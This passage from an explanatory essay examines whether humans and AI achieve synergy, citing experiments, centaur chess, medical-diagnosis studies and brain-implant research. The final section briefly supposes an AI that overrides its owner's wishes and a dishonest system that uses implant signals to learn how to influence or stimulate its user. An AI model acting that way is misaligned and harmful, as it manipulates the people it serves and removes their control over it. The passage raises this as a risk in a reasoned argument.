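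On the reviews, people had the same kind of notice but made little use of it. Each review had only two possible answers, so a machine that is 20% accurate on some type of review is very useful, because the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. The machine was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary reviews, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other. Anyone who followed it on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on the other ten would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. The actual team scored 69%. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who knew the machine was probably wrong still did not know whether to overrule it.

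In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show mathematically that synergy depends on whether one party can recognise and correct the other's errors in each case. High accuracy on both sides is not enough, and a fixed rule such as "go with whoever is more accurate overall" can only match the better party. In an analysis of seven clinical studies, they also found what they call a dominance trap, in which doctors corrected the machine less when it was much better than they were, and so missed mistakes they might have caught. Synergy is still possible with some automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it), provided that the person and the machine tend to go wrong on different cases.

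### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse a good machine by misjudging how much new information its advice gives them. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If we know only that one of them flagged a patient, the patient has about a 6.5% chance of having the disease, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

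*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how informative two modest opinions can be when combined. But if the program looks at the same scan as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion, its flag adds nothing, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flag as an independent second opinion will put the chance at 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

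Amin and colleagues build a model around it. A person and a machine each estimate some unknown quantity from a set of clues, all equally informative, and some of the clues are in both sets. Let λ be the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Each source has a precision, which grows with the number of clues: write *p* for general background knowledge, *h* for the person's clues and *m* for the machine's. The expected squared error is 1/(*p* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*p* + *m*) for the machine alone. For a person who sees the machine's estimate and treats it as wholly independent, it is

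1/*S* + 2λ*m*/*S*², where *S* = *p* + *h* + *m*.

The first term is the error the person would make if none of the clues overlapped. The second is the extra error from the overlap, which arises partly because the machine contributes less new information and partly because the person counts the shared clues twice.

Suppose the person has five clues and their background knowledge is worth as much as five more. The table compares two machines, with errors scaled so that someone with only the background knowledge has an error of 1.

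| | Machine with 5 clues, 2 shared | Machine with 10 clues, 4 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Machine alone | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Person who double-counts, with the machine | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| Ideal reasoner, with the machine | 0.412 | 0.327 |

With the weaker machine, even the person who double-counts the shared clues achieves synergy. With the stronger one, that person still gains a great deal from the machine but does worse than the machine alone. The ideal reasoner allows for the shared clues and outperforms both machines. In this model, that is true whenever the person knows something the machine doesn't, so synergy fails only because of how people use the advice.

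If the person already has more than half of the machine's clues and double-counts them, they do worse with a weak machine than with none. In the example, if the person has more than three-quarters of the clues, no machine, however strong, produces synergy.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines keep improving and people get no better at using them, the machine alone will eventually win. That depends on an assumption. They hold λ fixed while the machine gains clues, so the machine keeps acquiring more of the person's clues along with new ones. Rearranging their formulas shows that the machine alone beats the double-counting person only when

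*h* < (2*c* − 1)(*p* + *m*),

where *c* is the share of the person's clues that the machine also has. If *c* is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and the machine never wins. A nurse who learns most of what matters by touching patients and talking to them could go on improving the result however good the software became, provided the software had no way to get at that information.

The model is theoretical and includes no new data on how people behave. The used-car experiment offers some support for it. Some participants saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications as well as its overall advice. When the two verdicts agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, even though Mishra and colleagues had designed the experiment so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted,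 they behaved no differently from participants who hadn't seen them.

### Whether people could learn to do better

Most of these experiments give people little chance to find out how good the machine is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies gave people feedback on which of their answers were right.

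Teams that received feedback did somewhat better. Compared with the better of the person or machine working alone, teams scored 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the machine explained its answers, with scores of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. When the machine gave no explanation, feedback seemed to make no difference. This may be because people need to see outcomes before they can tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one.

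The idea is promising, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations, and the 0.30 could still be due to chance. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Feedback is also hard to get in many real jobs. A border officer who admits a traveller with a false passport may never find out. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, and they call for experiments that test the effect directly.

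A trivia tournament gives a better idea of what practised people can do. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams that also drafted two AI systems for each game. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw the two machines' answers with explanations, then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen machine's answers 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%. Even a perfect choice between the two machines on every question would have reached only 77.6%.

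Synergy is therefore possible when the machines are much better than the people, contrary to the pattern in the 2024 review. Players also got better at choosing between the two machines when they disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% of the time by the later rounds. But they were still prone to double-counting. When one machine shared their wrong answer and the other had the right one, they failed to switch in 64.5% of cases.

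However, the tournament was unusually favourable to teamwork. Its writers aimed for questions that neither people nor machines could easily answer alone, and on which each could make up for the other's weaknesses. The AI systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now well behind the best. Each team also had two machines and up to three people, so part of the gain may have come simply from team size. Gor and colleagues have shown that skilled people can learn to choose well between machines, but an office that buys one system and gives it to one employee shouldn't expect gains this large.

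### Work the experiments leave out

The 2024 review included only experiments that measured the person and the machine separately. This excluded tasks that either the person or the machine cannot do alone, where the case for working together is strongest. The 2026 review dropped this requirement when it measured augmentation, but any test of synergy has to keep it.

The experiments in the 2024 review also cover a narrow range of arrangements. About nine in ten comparisons involved choosing between options or giving a number, and all took place in a laboratory or online, with one task at a time. Only two of the 370 involved a machine that acts unless a person stops it, so the review provides almost no evidence about an operator who is on the loop at a missile battery. In most of the pairs, the machine offers an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. These pairs would not count as teams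 by the National Academies committee's test, so the results are stronger evidence about how people take advice from machines than about how they work together with them.

Average accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. The people who reduced their team's correct answers by 40 in 1,000 on the hotel reviews did no great harm. In a cancer clinic, a doctor with the same record might still be worth having if the mistakes she fixed were missed tumours and the ones she introduced were unnecessary second scans. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend scores that account for how serious each mistake is, along with time and money. Those scores could also favour the machine alone, since a pair that is slightly more accurate may be far slower and more expensive.

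Perhaps the largest omission from experiments with a known right answer is the work that Licklider thought people should keep, such as setting the goals and asking the questions. The researcher has already done that work, so these experiments can't show whether people and machines together would choose better problems than either would alone.

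## Whether the human contribution lasts

The third premise of the augmentation argument is that people will keep contributing as machines improve. Chess is a good test of this because within a few decades engines (chess-playing programs) went from far weaker than the best players to far stronger, and players worked with them along the way.

### Chess played with engines

In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a new format in which each player could consult a chess engine. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with engines they drew 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The match did not test synergy, because no engine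 competed alone.

A better test came in 2005, when an online "freestyle" tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. The entrants included Hydra, a chess supercomputer, and grandmasters using engines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who were skilled at directing several engines on three ordinary computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Enthusiasts came to call teams of people and computers centaurs.

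One tournament is weak evidence for such a general lesson. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used the engine Stockfish 4 in 2013 to evaluate the moves from all eight tournaments in the 2005–2008 freestyle series, along with games between unaided engines from the same years. He ranked 850 freestyle performances against 849 by engines, so each group would have filled about half of the top places if they were equally good. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but slightly less than half when ranked by the average size of their errors.

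The move Stockfish ranks first is not always the best one, and a team that played whatever most of its engines recommended might often match Stockfish without understanding much. So even in the best years of centaur chess, the centaurs' advantage over engines depended on the measure used.

The human contribution to centaur chess did not last. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, recalls that the person usually added little chess judgment and instead chose which engine to follow when the engines disagreed. This stopped helping once engines became strong enough. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that combining different styles of play could still improve results, but they used a program to choose between them. It drew on up to ten systems, switched to another when one got stuck, and played better than the company's engine AlphaZero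 alone. Kasparov was right that process matters, but people can often program a process they can describe.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess may be an exception. Players have days for each move, and the international federation lets them consult engines as long as they make the final decision themselves. Jon Edwards, a recent world champion, thinks people still plan better than engines. In one game of his championship final, he needed to make his opponent advance a pawn one square. It took him 38 moves, in a sequence he believes no computer would have found. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

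Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Edwards reportedly won only two games in that final, one because an opponent entered the wrong move and the other because an opponent withdrew. Players say they contribute by preparing openings, comparing engines and telling them which lines to examine more deeply. This may well improve their analysis, but the results can't show whether it does. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a player who improves on the engine will still draw with anyone whose engine is good enough, so the results would be the same if people added nothing. A test would have to match experienced players against novices who only enter the moves chosen by the same engines on the same hardware.

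A person can always play the engine's move and so do no harm, but someone who always does so adds nothing.

### Cyborg periods

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, who research AI and its long-term effects, generalised the history of chess into a model with three periods. In the human period, people outperform machines. In the "cyborg period", people and machines together outperform either alone. In the AI period, machines outperform people, and adding a person makes no real difference.

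The timing of the cyborg period differs between fields. Some may pass through it very quickly or skip it, and others may never leave it. The order in which fields change also matters. If machines take over AI research before they can help people and institutions coordinate, AI may advance quickly without people getting any better at agreeing what to do about it. Kulveit and Hadshar think that even brief cyborg periods could be decisive in fields like these, and that people should practise working with AI before those periods begin.

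The third premise is effectively that the cyborg period never ends, at least in enough fields to matter. The model does not establish whether this is true, but there is a practical way to tell when the period has ended. Suppose you have $1,000 to divide between human and machine work on a project. If you get the best result by spending almost nothing on people, the cyborg period has ended for that kind of project, even if a person with unlimited time could still improve the result a little.

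The human contribution lasts for less time where speed matters. Automated traders can act in under 10 milliseconds, while a person takes about 250 milliseconds to react, so having a trader approve each order loses more through delay than the trader's judgment could add. But a company gains little from choosing a new chief executive 100 times faster, so it has more reason to let people and machines deliberate together.

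The human contribution lasts longer when people hold information that machines lack, as in the model of Amin and colleagues. This advantage weakens when someone installs a camera or starts recording conversations on a hospital ward.

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Chess fans still follow Magnus Carlsen, although an engine on a phone would beat him. This kind of demand could last indefinitely and may preserve many jobs, but it doesn't support the third premise, because Carlsen's appeal doesn't depend on improving an engine's play.

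Laws can require human involvement after it has stopped helping, or end it too early. A pilot program in Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions by itself. Physicians agreed with the system's suggestion in 91% of the cases they reviewed, according to TechTarget's *Mayo Clinic, Microsoft join forces on frontier health AI model*. The case for requiring a doctor's approval depends on whether the physicians or the system were right in the other 9%, and on how much harm the mistakes would do.

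### Diagnosis

A study published in *Science* in October 2026 makes it less certain that medicine has a long cyborg period ahead of it. Microsoft AI announced the study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the test in *SDBench*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record, and invents a realistic result if the record has none. Once the doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, another program scores it from 1 to 5 against the true one and counts 4 or 5 as correct.

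Microsoft's diagnostic system got 83.2% right on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The system's tests would also have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians'.

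The doctors could use reference materials, but each worked alone. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that cases this hard normally go to specialists or whole teams, none of whom took part. Microsoft's system used several AI agents, including one that asks the patient questions, one that orders tests and one that challenges the others' conclusions. As in chess, software now does a job that a human partner might have done. The extra agents aren't always needed, though. GPT-5 scored 78.9% by itself on the hard cases, and adding agents made hardly any difference on the emergency cases.

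The study compares machines with people, so it does not measure what a doctor and the system would achieve together. Its figures allow a rough estimate of how hard it would be for the pair to do better than the system alone. Suppose the doctor's mistakes on the hard cases are independent of the system's. The doctor would then be right and the system wrong in about 6% of cases (36.1% of the remaining 16.8%), and the reverse would hold in about 53%. A doctor who knew exactly when to overrule the system could raise the score from 83% to about 89%. But when only one of the two is right, it is the system about nine times in ten, so the doctor would need to be very selective. If doctors also tend to get wrong the cases that the system gets wrong, there is even less to gain.

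Specialists would probably have more to add, and so would doctors who can see the patient. Another study in Science, from April 2026, used records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model o1 found the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases at the first stage, against roughly 50 to 55% for two physicians. Its lead shrank at later stages, when more information about each patient was available. The model received only text, while doctors also use images, sounds and how a patient behaves. According to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), none of the researchers think their results support replacing doctors. Still, o1 dates from 2024, and later systems could use images and sound.

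A third study from April 2026 seems to leave doctors a clearer role. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes how Arya Rao and colleagues gave 21 models 29 written cases. The models were much better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities early on, and every model failed at the early task more than 80% of the time. Rao concludes that the models struggle at the open-ended start of a case. This is hard to reconcile with o1's large lead at the first stage in Boston. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because a list can include the right answer and still be incomplete.

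A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues did measure the team, randomly assigning 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Vaccaro and colleagues' broader 2026 review of generative AI found no synergy on average, although the quiz players showed that skilled people can achieve it. A similar test in medicine would give specialists one of the best current systems, let them practise with it, and also test the system alone.

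### Choosing experiments

Choosing which experiments to run sounds more like the judgment that Licklider wanted to leave to people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent always wrote the code and ran the experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

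Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They measured efficiency with a "compute multiplier":

multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed,

where both figures are for reaching the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Multipliers for leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

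An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for one led by an expert, mostly because of the difference in pay. A laboratory could run the model 32 times for the price of one expert-led run. To justify the added cost, an expert would have to improve a single run by more than those extra attempts could.

The experts used an AI system to write their code, but chose and interpreted experiments without AI help. TasteVal therefore compares a person directing a machine with one machine directing another, and does not test an expert and a model deciding together. Some evidence suggests that such a pair could do well. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. But a laboratory can put "measure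 the noise first" in a prompt and, if that helps, do the same for every future model without keeping the expert who thought of it.

People have less of an advantage in originality here than one might expect. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify the experts' solutions and 540 of the final solutions that models submitted, and it found no truly new component in either group.

People may do better than AI models when the goal is vague. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the model Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, and its multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. No expert attempted the harder version, so experts' performance might have dropped just as much.

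### Whether judgment moves to other tasks

TasteVal gave its researchers problems that somebody had already chosen. The best case for a lasting human contribution begins with that choice. It holds that when machines take over one task, people's judgment becomes more valuable at the next: deciding which problems deserve attention, saying what would count as a solution, and checking whether the machine has found one. Licklider's own work supports this. Computers took over the plotting that had filled his days, and scientists spent more time interpreting the plots.

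Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people's work should move towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing machines, though they admit that this shift is barely visible in labour data so far. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) says that human scientists are still better at recognising which questions are important rather than merely tractable. His view carries some weight because he built Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast, and he expects machines to automate much more of science.

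There is also some direct evidence from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals. The study kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had clear preferences. It estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. The model Claude Fable 5 agreed only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. However, the test treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The gap may also be temporary. Language models trained on journals' past decisions have predicted how management research ideas would fare better than panels of editors did, on a test where general-purpose models barely beat chance.

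Chess is a reason for caution about the argument that human judgment will move to new tasks. In chess it did move, from choosing moves to choosing between engines, but then a program took over that task too. Something similar has recently happened in long research projects. On an earlier set of AI research tasks that Margondai and colleagues discuss, AI agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. In TasteVal, the best model was ahead of the experts with a budget of 40 chip hours.

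People's knowledge of what they want seems to be a permanent human contribution. Nobody else can decide this for them, so even a very capable machine that served them would need to ask. But they contribute this as the people the work is for, without taking part in the work itself. A patient who would rather keep walking than live a year longer tells her surgeons something essential to her treatment, but she doesn't help perform the surgery.

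One could test whether judgment about problems will stay with people by letting a model choose some research projects alone, letting researchers with the same model and budget choose others, and comparing the results several years later. If the model alone did as well, people would no longer be adding anything to the choice. Oversight could be tested in a similar way. If supervisors spoiled good decisions as often as they corrected bad ones, their checking would not improve the results. Defenders of the argument could respond each time that human judgment is now needed for a different task, so they need to say beforehand which tasks they expect people to keep.

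They also need those tasks to last long enough for people to learn them. According to Margondai and colleagues, where AI has overtaken experts, it has often risen from well below their level to match or pass it in one to two years. Training a specialist doctor takes more than ten years.

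## Merging people with machines

If AI can overtake specialists faster than anyone can train them, people might do better to join the machines than to keep looking for work beside them. This is the boldest version of the hope for augmentation. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. His argument has four premises:

1. People are already part machine, because they do so much of their remembering and thinking with phones and computers.
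2. What holds them back is how slowly they exchange information with those machines.
3. A brain implant can remove this limit.
4. People joined to AI in this way will keep pace with it, and so keep control.

In a 2018 interview quoted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), Musk called this "a bandwidth problem" and said that fingers are too slow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a more complete merger in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects tiny robots to connect people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and most human thinking to eventually happen outside the brain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his essay *The Merge* (2017) that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so merging is probably the best outcome. He used the word loosely, counting close friendship with a chatbot as one form of merging.

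The claim that people have already merged with their phones is the easiest to accept, and some philosophers even count a notebook as part of its owner's mind. But phones also show that people can merge with machines without surgery, so the case for an implant depends on it being faster than a phone.

### From electrode to cursor

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neuralink's N1 implant detects these with 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026). A surgeon places the implant in the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Neurons there still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand, although the signal never reaches the muscles.

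A program called a decoder then has to work out what movement the person intends. To calibrate it, the person tries to follow a moving cursor while the computer records the spikes at each electrode. A simple decoder treats the cursor's speed to the right as a weighted sum:

*v* = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*n*ₖ

*n*₁ is the number of spikes the first electrode picked up in the last fraction of a second minus its usual number, and *w*₁ is a weight set during calibration. Suppose there are only two electrodes, with weights of 2 and −1. If the first picks up three more spikes than usual and the second picks up one fewer, the cursor moves right at 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7 units. Real decoders are more elaborate, but they also learn a link between firing and intended movement. The user watches the cursor and corrects its course. Neuralink reports that within minutes participants stop thinking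 about their hand and just move the cursor.

Neuralink's N1 implant reads attempts to move, which are a small part of brain activity, and sends nothing back. A two-way link would also have to stimulate the brain. Neuralink plans to do this with Blindsight, an implant that would turn a camera's images into electrical patterns in the visual cortex of blind people. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026), the company had reported no human recipient by November 2026. Musk has said the first users would see something like Atari graphics.

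### What implants do for paralysed people

More than 30 people have received Neuralink's implant, and UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* counts seven of them in Britain. Its rival Synchron has implanted ten people, according to TecnoAndroid's *Neuralink, via libera FDA allo studio decisivo per la SLA*. More than 100 people have temporarily had Precision Neuroscience's device on the surface of their brain. NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* reports that hundreds of people have received such devices in all.

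Neuralink measures cursor control with a game in which the user clicks on whichever square of a grid lights up. The score, in bits per second, is

*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*)/*t*,

where *N* is the number of squares, *C* and *W* are the numbers of correct and wrong clicks, and *t* is the time in seconds. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so one a second with no mistakes gives a score of 9.8. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's published figures, reports that able-bodied people with a mouse average 8 to 10. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters.

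This is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move their hands. One participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. However, the published rates come from the company and describe some of its most successful users. Neuralink's first study, PRIME, has 15 participants and no comparison group, according to registry data reproduced by Veeva. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* shows that results from the company's speech study, VOICE, are not due until October 2029.

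On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface in the country. A pivotal trial tests whether a final design is safe and effective enough to sell. LINK will recruit American adults severely paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Participants need a reliable caregiver and should expect to stay in the trial for about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink did not announce how many people will take part or when the trial will end.

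Long-term safety is still uncertain. Within weeks of Neuralink's first operation, in January 2024, about 85% of the threads had come loose from Noland Arbaugh's brain, and he temporarily lost control of the cursor. Engineers restored it by changing the decoder. Neuralink says that no participant has had a serious adverse effect from the device. But *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews the whole field and finds small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term monitoring. Some makers have also gone out of business and left patients with unsupported implants.

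A paralysed person may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person who can already use a mouse has much less to gain. The timetable is also a problem for anyone who hopes to keep up with AI. After a trial, the US regulator may take another 12 to 18 months to review an application. If LINK needs its full 24 months, approval for people with ALS is unlikely before the end of 2029, and that approval would not cover healthy people.

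### A plan to use ultrasound

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid electrodes. In January 2026 it announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI and other investors, as The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reported. The company, which describes itself as a long-term research laboratory, plans to connect with neurons through molecules and carry information by ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) adds that the company wants to infer neural activity from changes in blood flow.

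Ultrasound could cover far more of the brain than a thousand electrodes can. But blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity, so a link that relied on it alone would be slow. The skull also distorts ultrasound. In June 2026 another company, Aleph, published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made with ultrasound through an intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) rightly calls this a milestone, but imaging blood vessels is still far from reading what someone intends to write. Merge Labs has a research plan but no product that anyone could test against Musk's argument.

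### The speed of human thought

Whether an implant could remove the bottleneck depends on where the bottleneck is. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. An expert typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count towards this rate, because they don't change the text.

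Slow fingers might explain that figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. In one record attempt, the competitor took 12.78 seconds in total and spent about 5.5 of them studying the cube. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. If the hands were the main limit, studying the cube should take far less time than solving it, but competitors tend to split their time about equally between the two.

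| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These figures vary tenfold, partly because researchers count information differently. The estimate of 39 bits a second for speech adjusts less for the predictability of language than the estimate for typing does. At one bit per character, a comfortable speaking rate of 160 words a minute is only 13 bits a second. But even 50 bits a second is tiny compared with the roughly 1.6 billion that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit.

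Musk's defenders can reply that all these tasks measure what people do, and that thought itself may be faster. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open empirical question. Neuralink's results offer a little evidence. If the hand were the bottleneck, users who bypass it should eventually perform far better than mouse users. So far the best have roughly matched them, as Zheng and Meister would predict. But today's decoders are imperfect, and the grid game also requires people to find each square, so people with better implants may still do somewhat better.

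Suppose an implant raises a person's output from 10 to 40 bits a second, and the person works with 1,000 AI agents that each write 100 words a second. (These figures are invented.) At five characters per word and one bit per character, the agents together produce 500,000 bits a second. That is 50,000 times the person's output without the implant and 12,500 times their output with it.

Even a few bits can matter a great deal. A single "no" can stop a missile launch, and a client can redirect an architect's whole office with one sentence. So people, the slow part of a joined system, could still supply its goals, as Licklider wanted. But they would not need an implant to choose goals and veto mistakes. A keyboard can carry those decisions, and Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could just use a telephone. No implant now in prospect comes close to being fast enough for people to follow everything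 the machines do.

The best reply comes from Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts that people make decisions slowly but argues that there is more to life than decisions. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right one when it shows a dog. Choosing the hoop takes only one bit of information. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss the experience of playing. Angle adds that extracting a small amount of information may require a detailed recording. A speed camera must photograph a number plate in high resolution, even though the number itself takes only a few bytes to send.

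Both points are good reasons to build implants with more electrodes for people who have lost movement or sight. They don't support Musk's argument, because an implant that makes an artificial arm feel like the user's own won't help that person keep pace with a thousand agents.

### Reading intentions and writing knowledge

An implant might also speed people up by acting on their intentions before they have finished forming them. A decoder can sometimes detect a word that a person is preparing to say. But people also prepare words that they then discard. Someone who receives an insulting email may consider a furious reply, a polite one and not replying, all within a few seconds. A system that sent the furious reply because its signal was strongest would be acting before the person had decided.

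Jiang distinguishes what a machine can decode from what a person has chosen, recognised and authorised. Prediction can save effort, as it does on a phone keyboard, but the person still has to confirm the result. As decoders improve, confirmation takes up a larger share of the time. Designers could drop that step, but the machine would then act on a guess about what its user wants. OpenAI similarly describes the challenge as reconstructing a person's intention without inventing it.

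The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people don't need a brain implant to take in more data, because the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second. Making sense of that data is harder, and a faster input would not speed it up. Each brain also stores ideas in its own way, so there is no common format for sending thoughts. Bostrom concludes that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, which would be less risky and easier to upgrade.

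The best answer to Bostrom is that brains adapt. People with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, learn to understand speech from a signal much cruder than the one a healthy ear provides. A brain might learn to use a stream of data from an AI in the same way. But that takes practice, and Jiang argues that physical skills cannot be learned without it. A pianist's brain activity would be of little use to someone with different hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Brain stimulation might help people learn faster, but whether it could ever transfer facts directly is not yet known.

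### Whether joining a machine keeps people in control

Even a perfect link between a person and a machine would not determine the machine's objectives. Russell objects to relying on human-machine teams because they work only if the machine already shares people's objectives, and the same objection applies to a merger. Altman hopes that merging would put everyone on one team, which assumes that the connection creates a common interest. It may only let each side find out faster what the other wants.

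In *Human Compatible*, Russell quotes Musk's answer to this worry. Musk compares AI to the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its reasoning. He thinks of the cortex as working alongside the older limbic system, which is involved in emotion and appetite. The cortex is more capable of reasoning, but much of its activity still goes toward satisfying the limbic system's drives. In the same way, AI could become a third layer that serves the other two.

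The comparison with the cortex and the limbic system is less reassuring than it sounds. Those two evolved together and live or die together, whereas a company builds and updates the AI and can run it in a data centre without any brain attached. The cortex also does not always serve the limbic system. People on a diet use it to override their hunger, and an AI that overrode its owner's wishes in the same way would leave the owner with little control.

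A link to the brain might nevertheless help with alignment. Implants can pick up signals that a person has noticed an error, so a machine could learn that it had done something unwelcome sooner than it would from typed feedback. However, an immediate reaction may differ from a considered judgment, as when a patient recoils from an injection she has good reason to want. A badly designed or dishonest system could also use these signals to learn which messages influence its user, and an implant that could stimulate the brain would give it a more direct means of influence. Because a faster link would make an untrustworthy machine more dangerous, people would need to solve the alignment problem before relying on the merger for protection.

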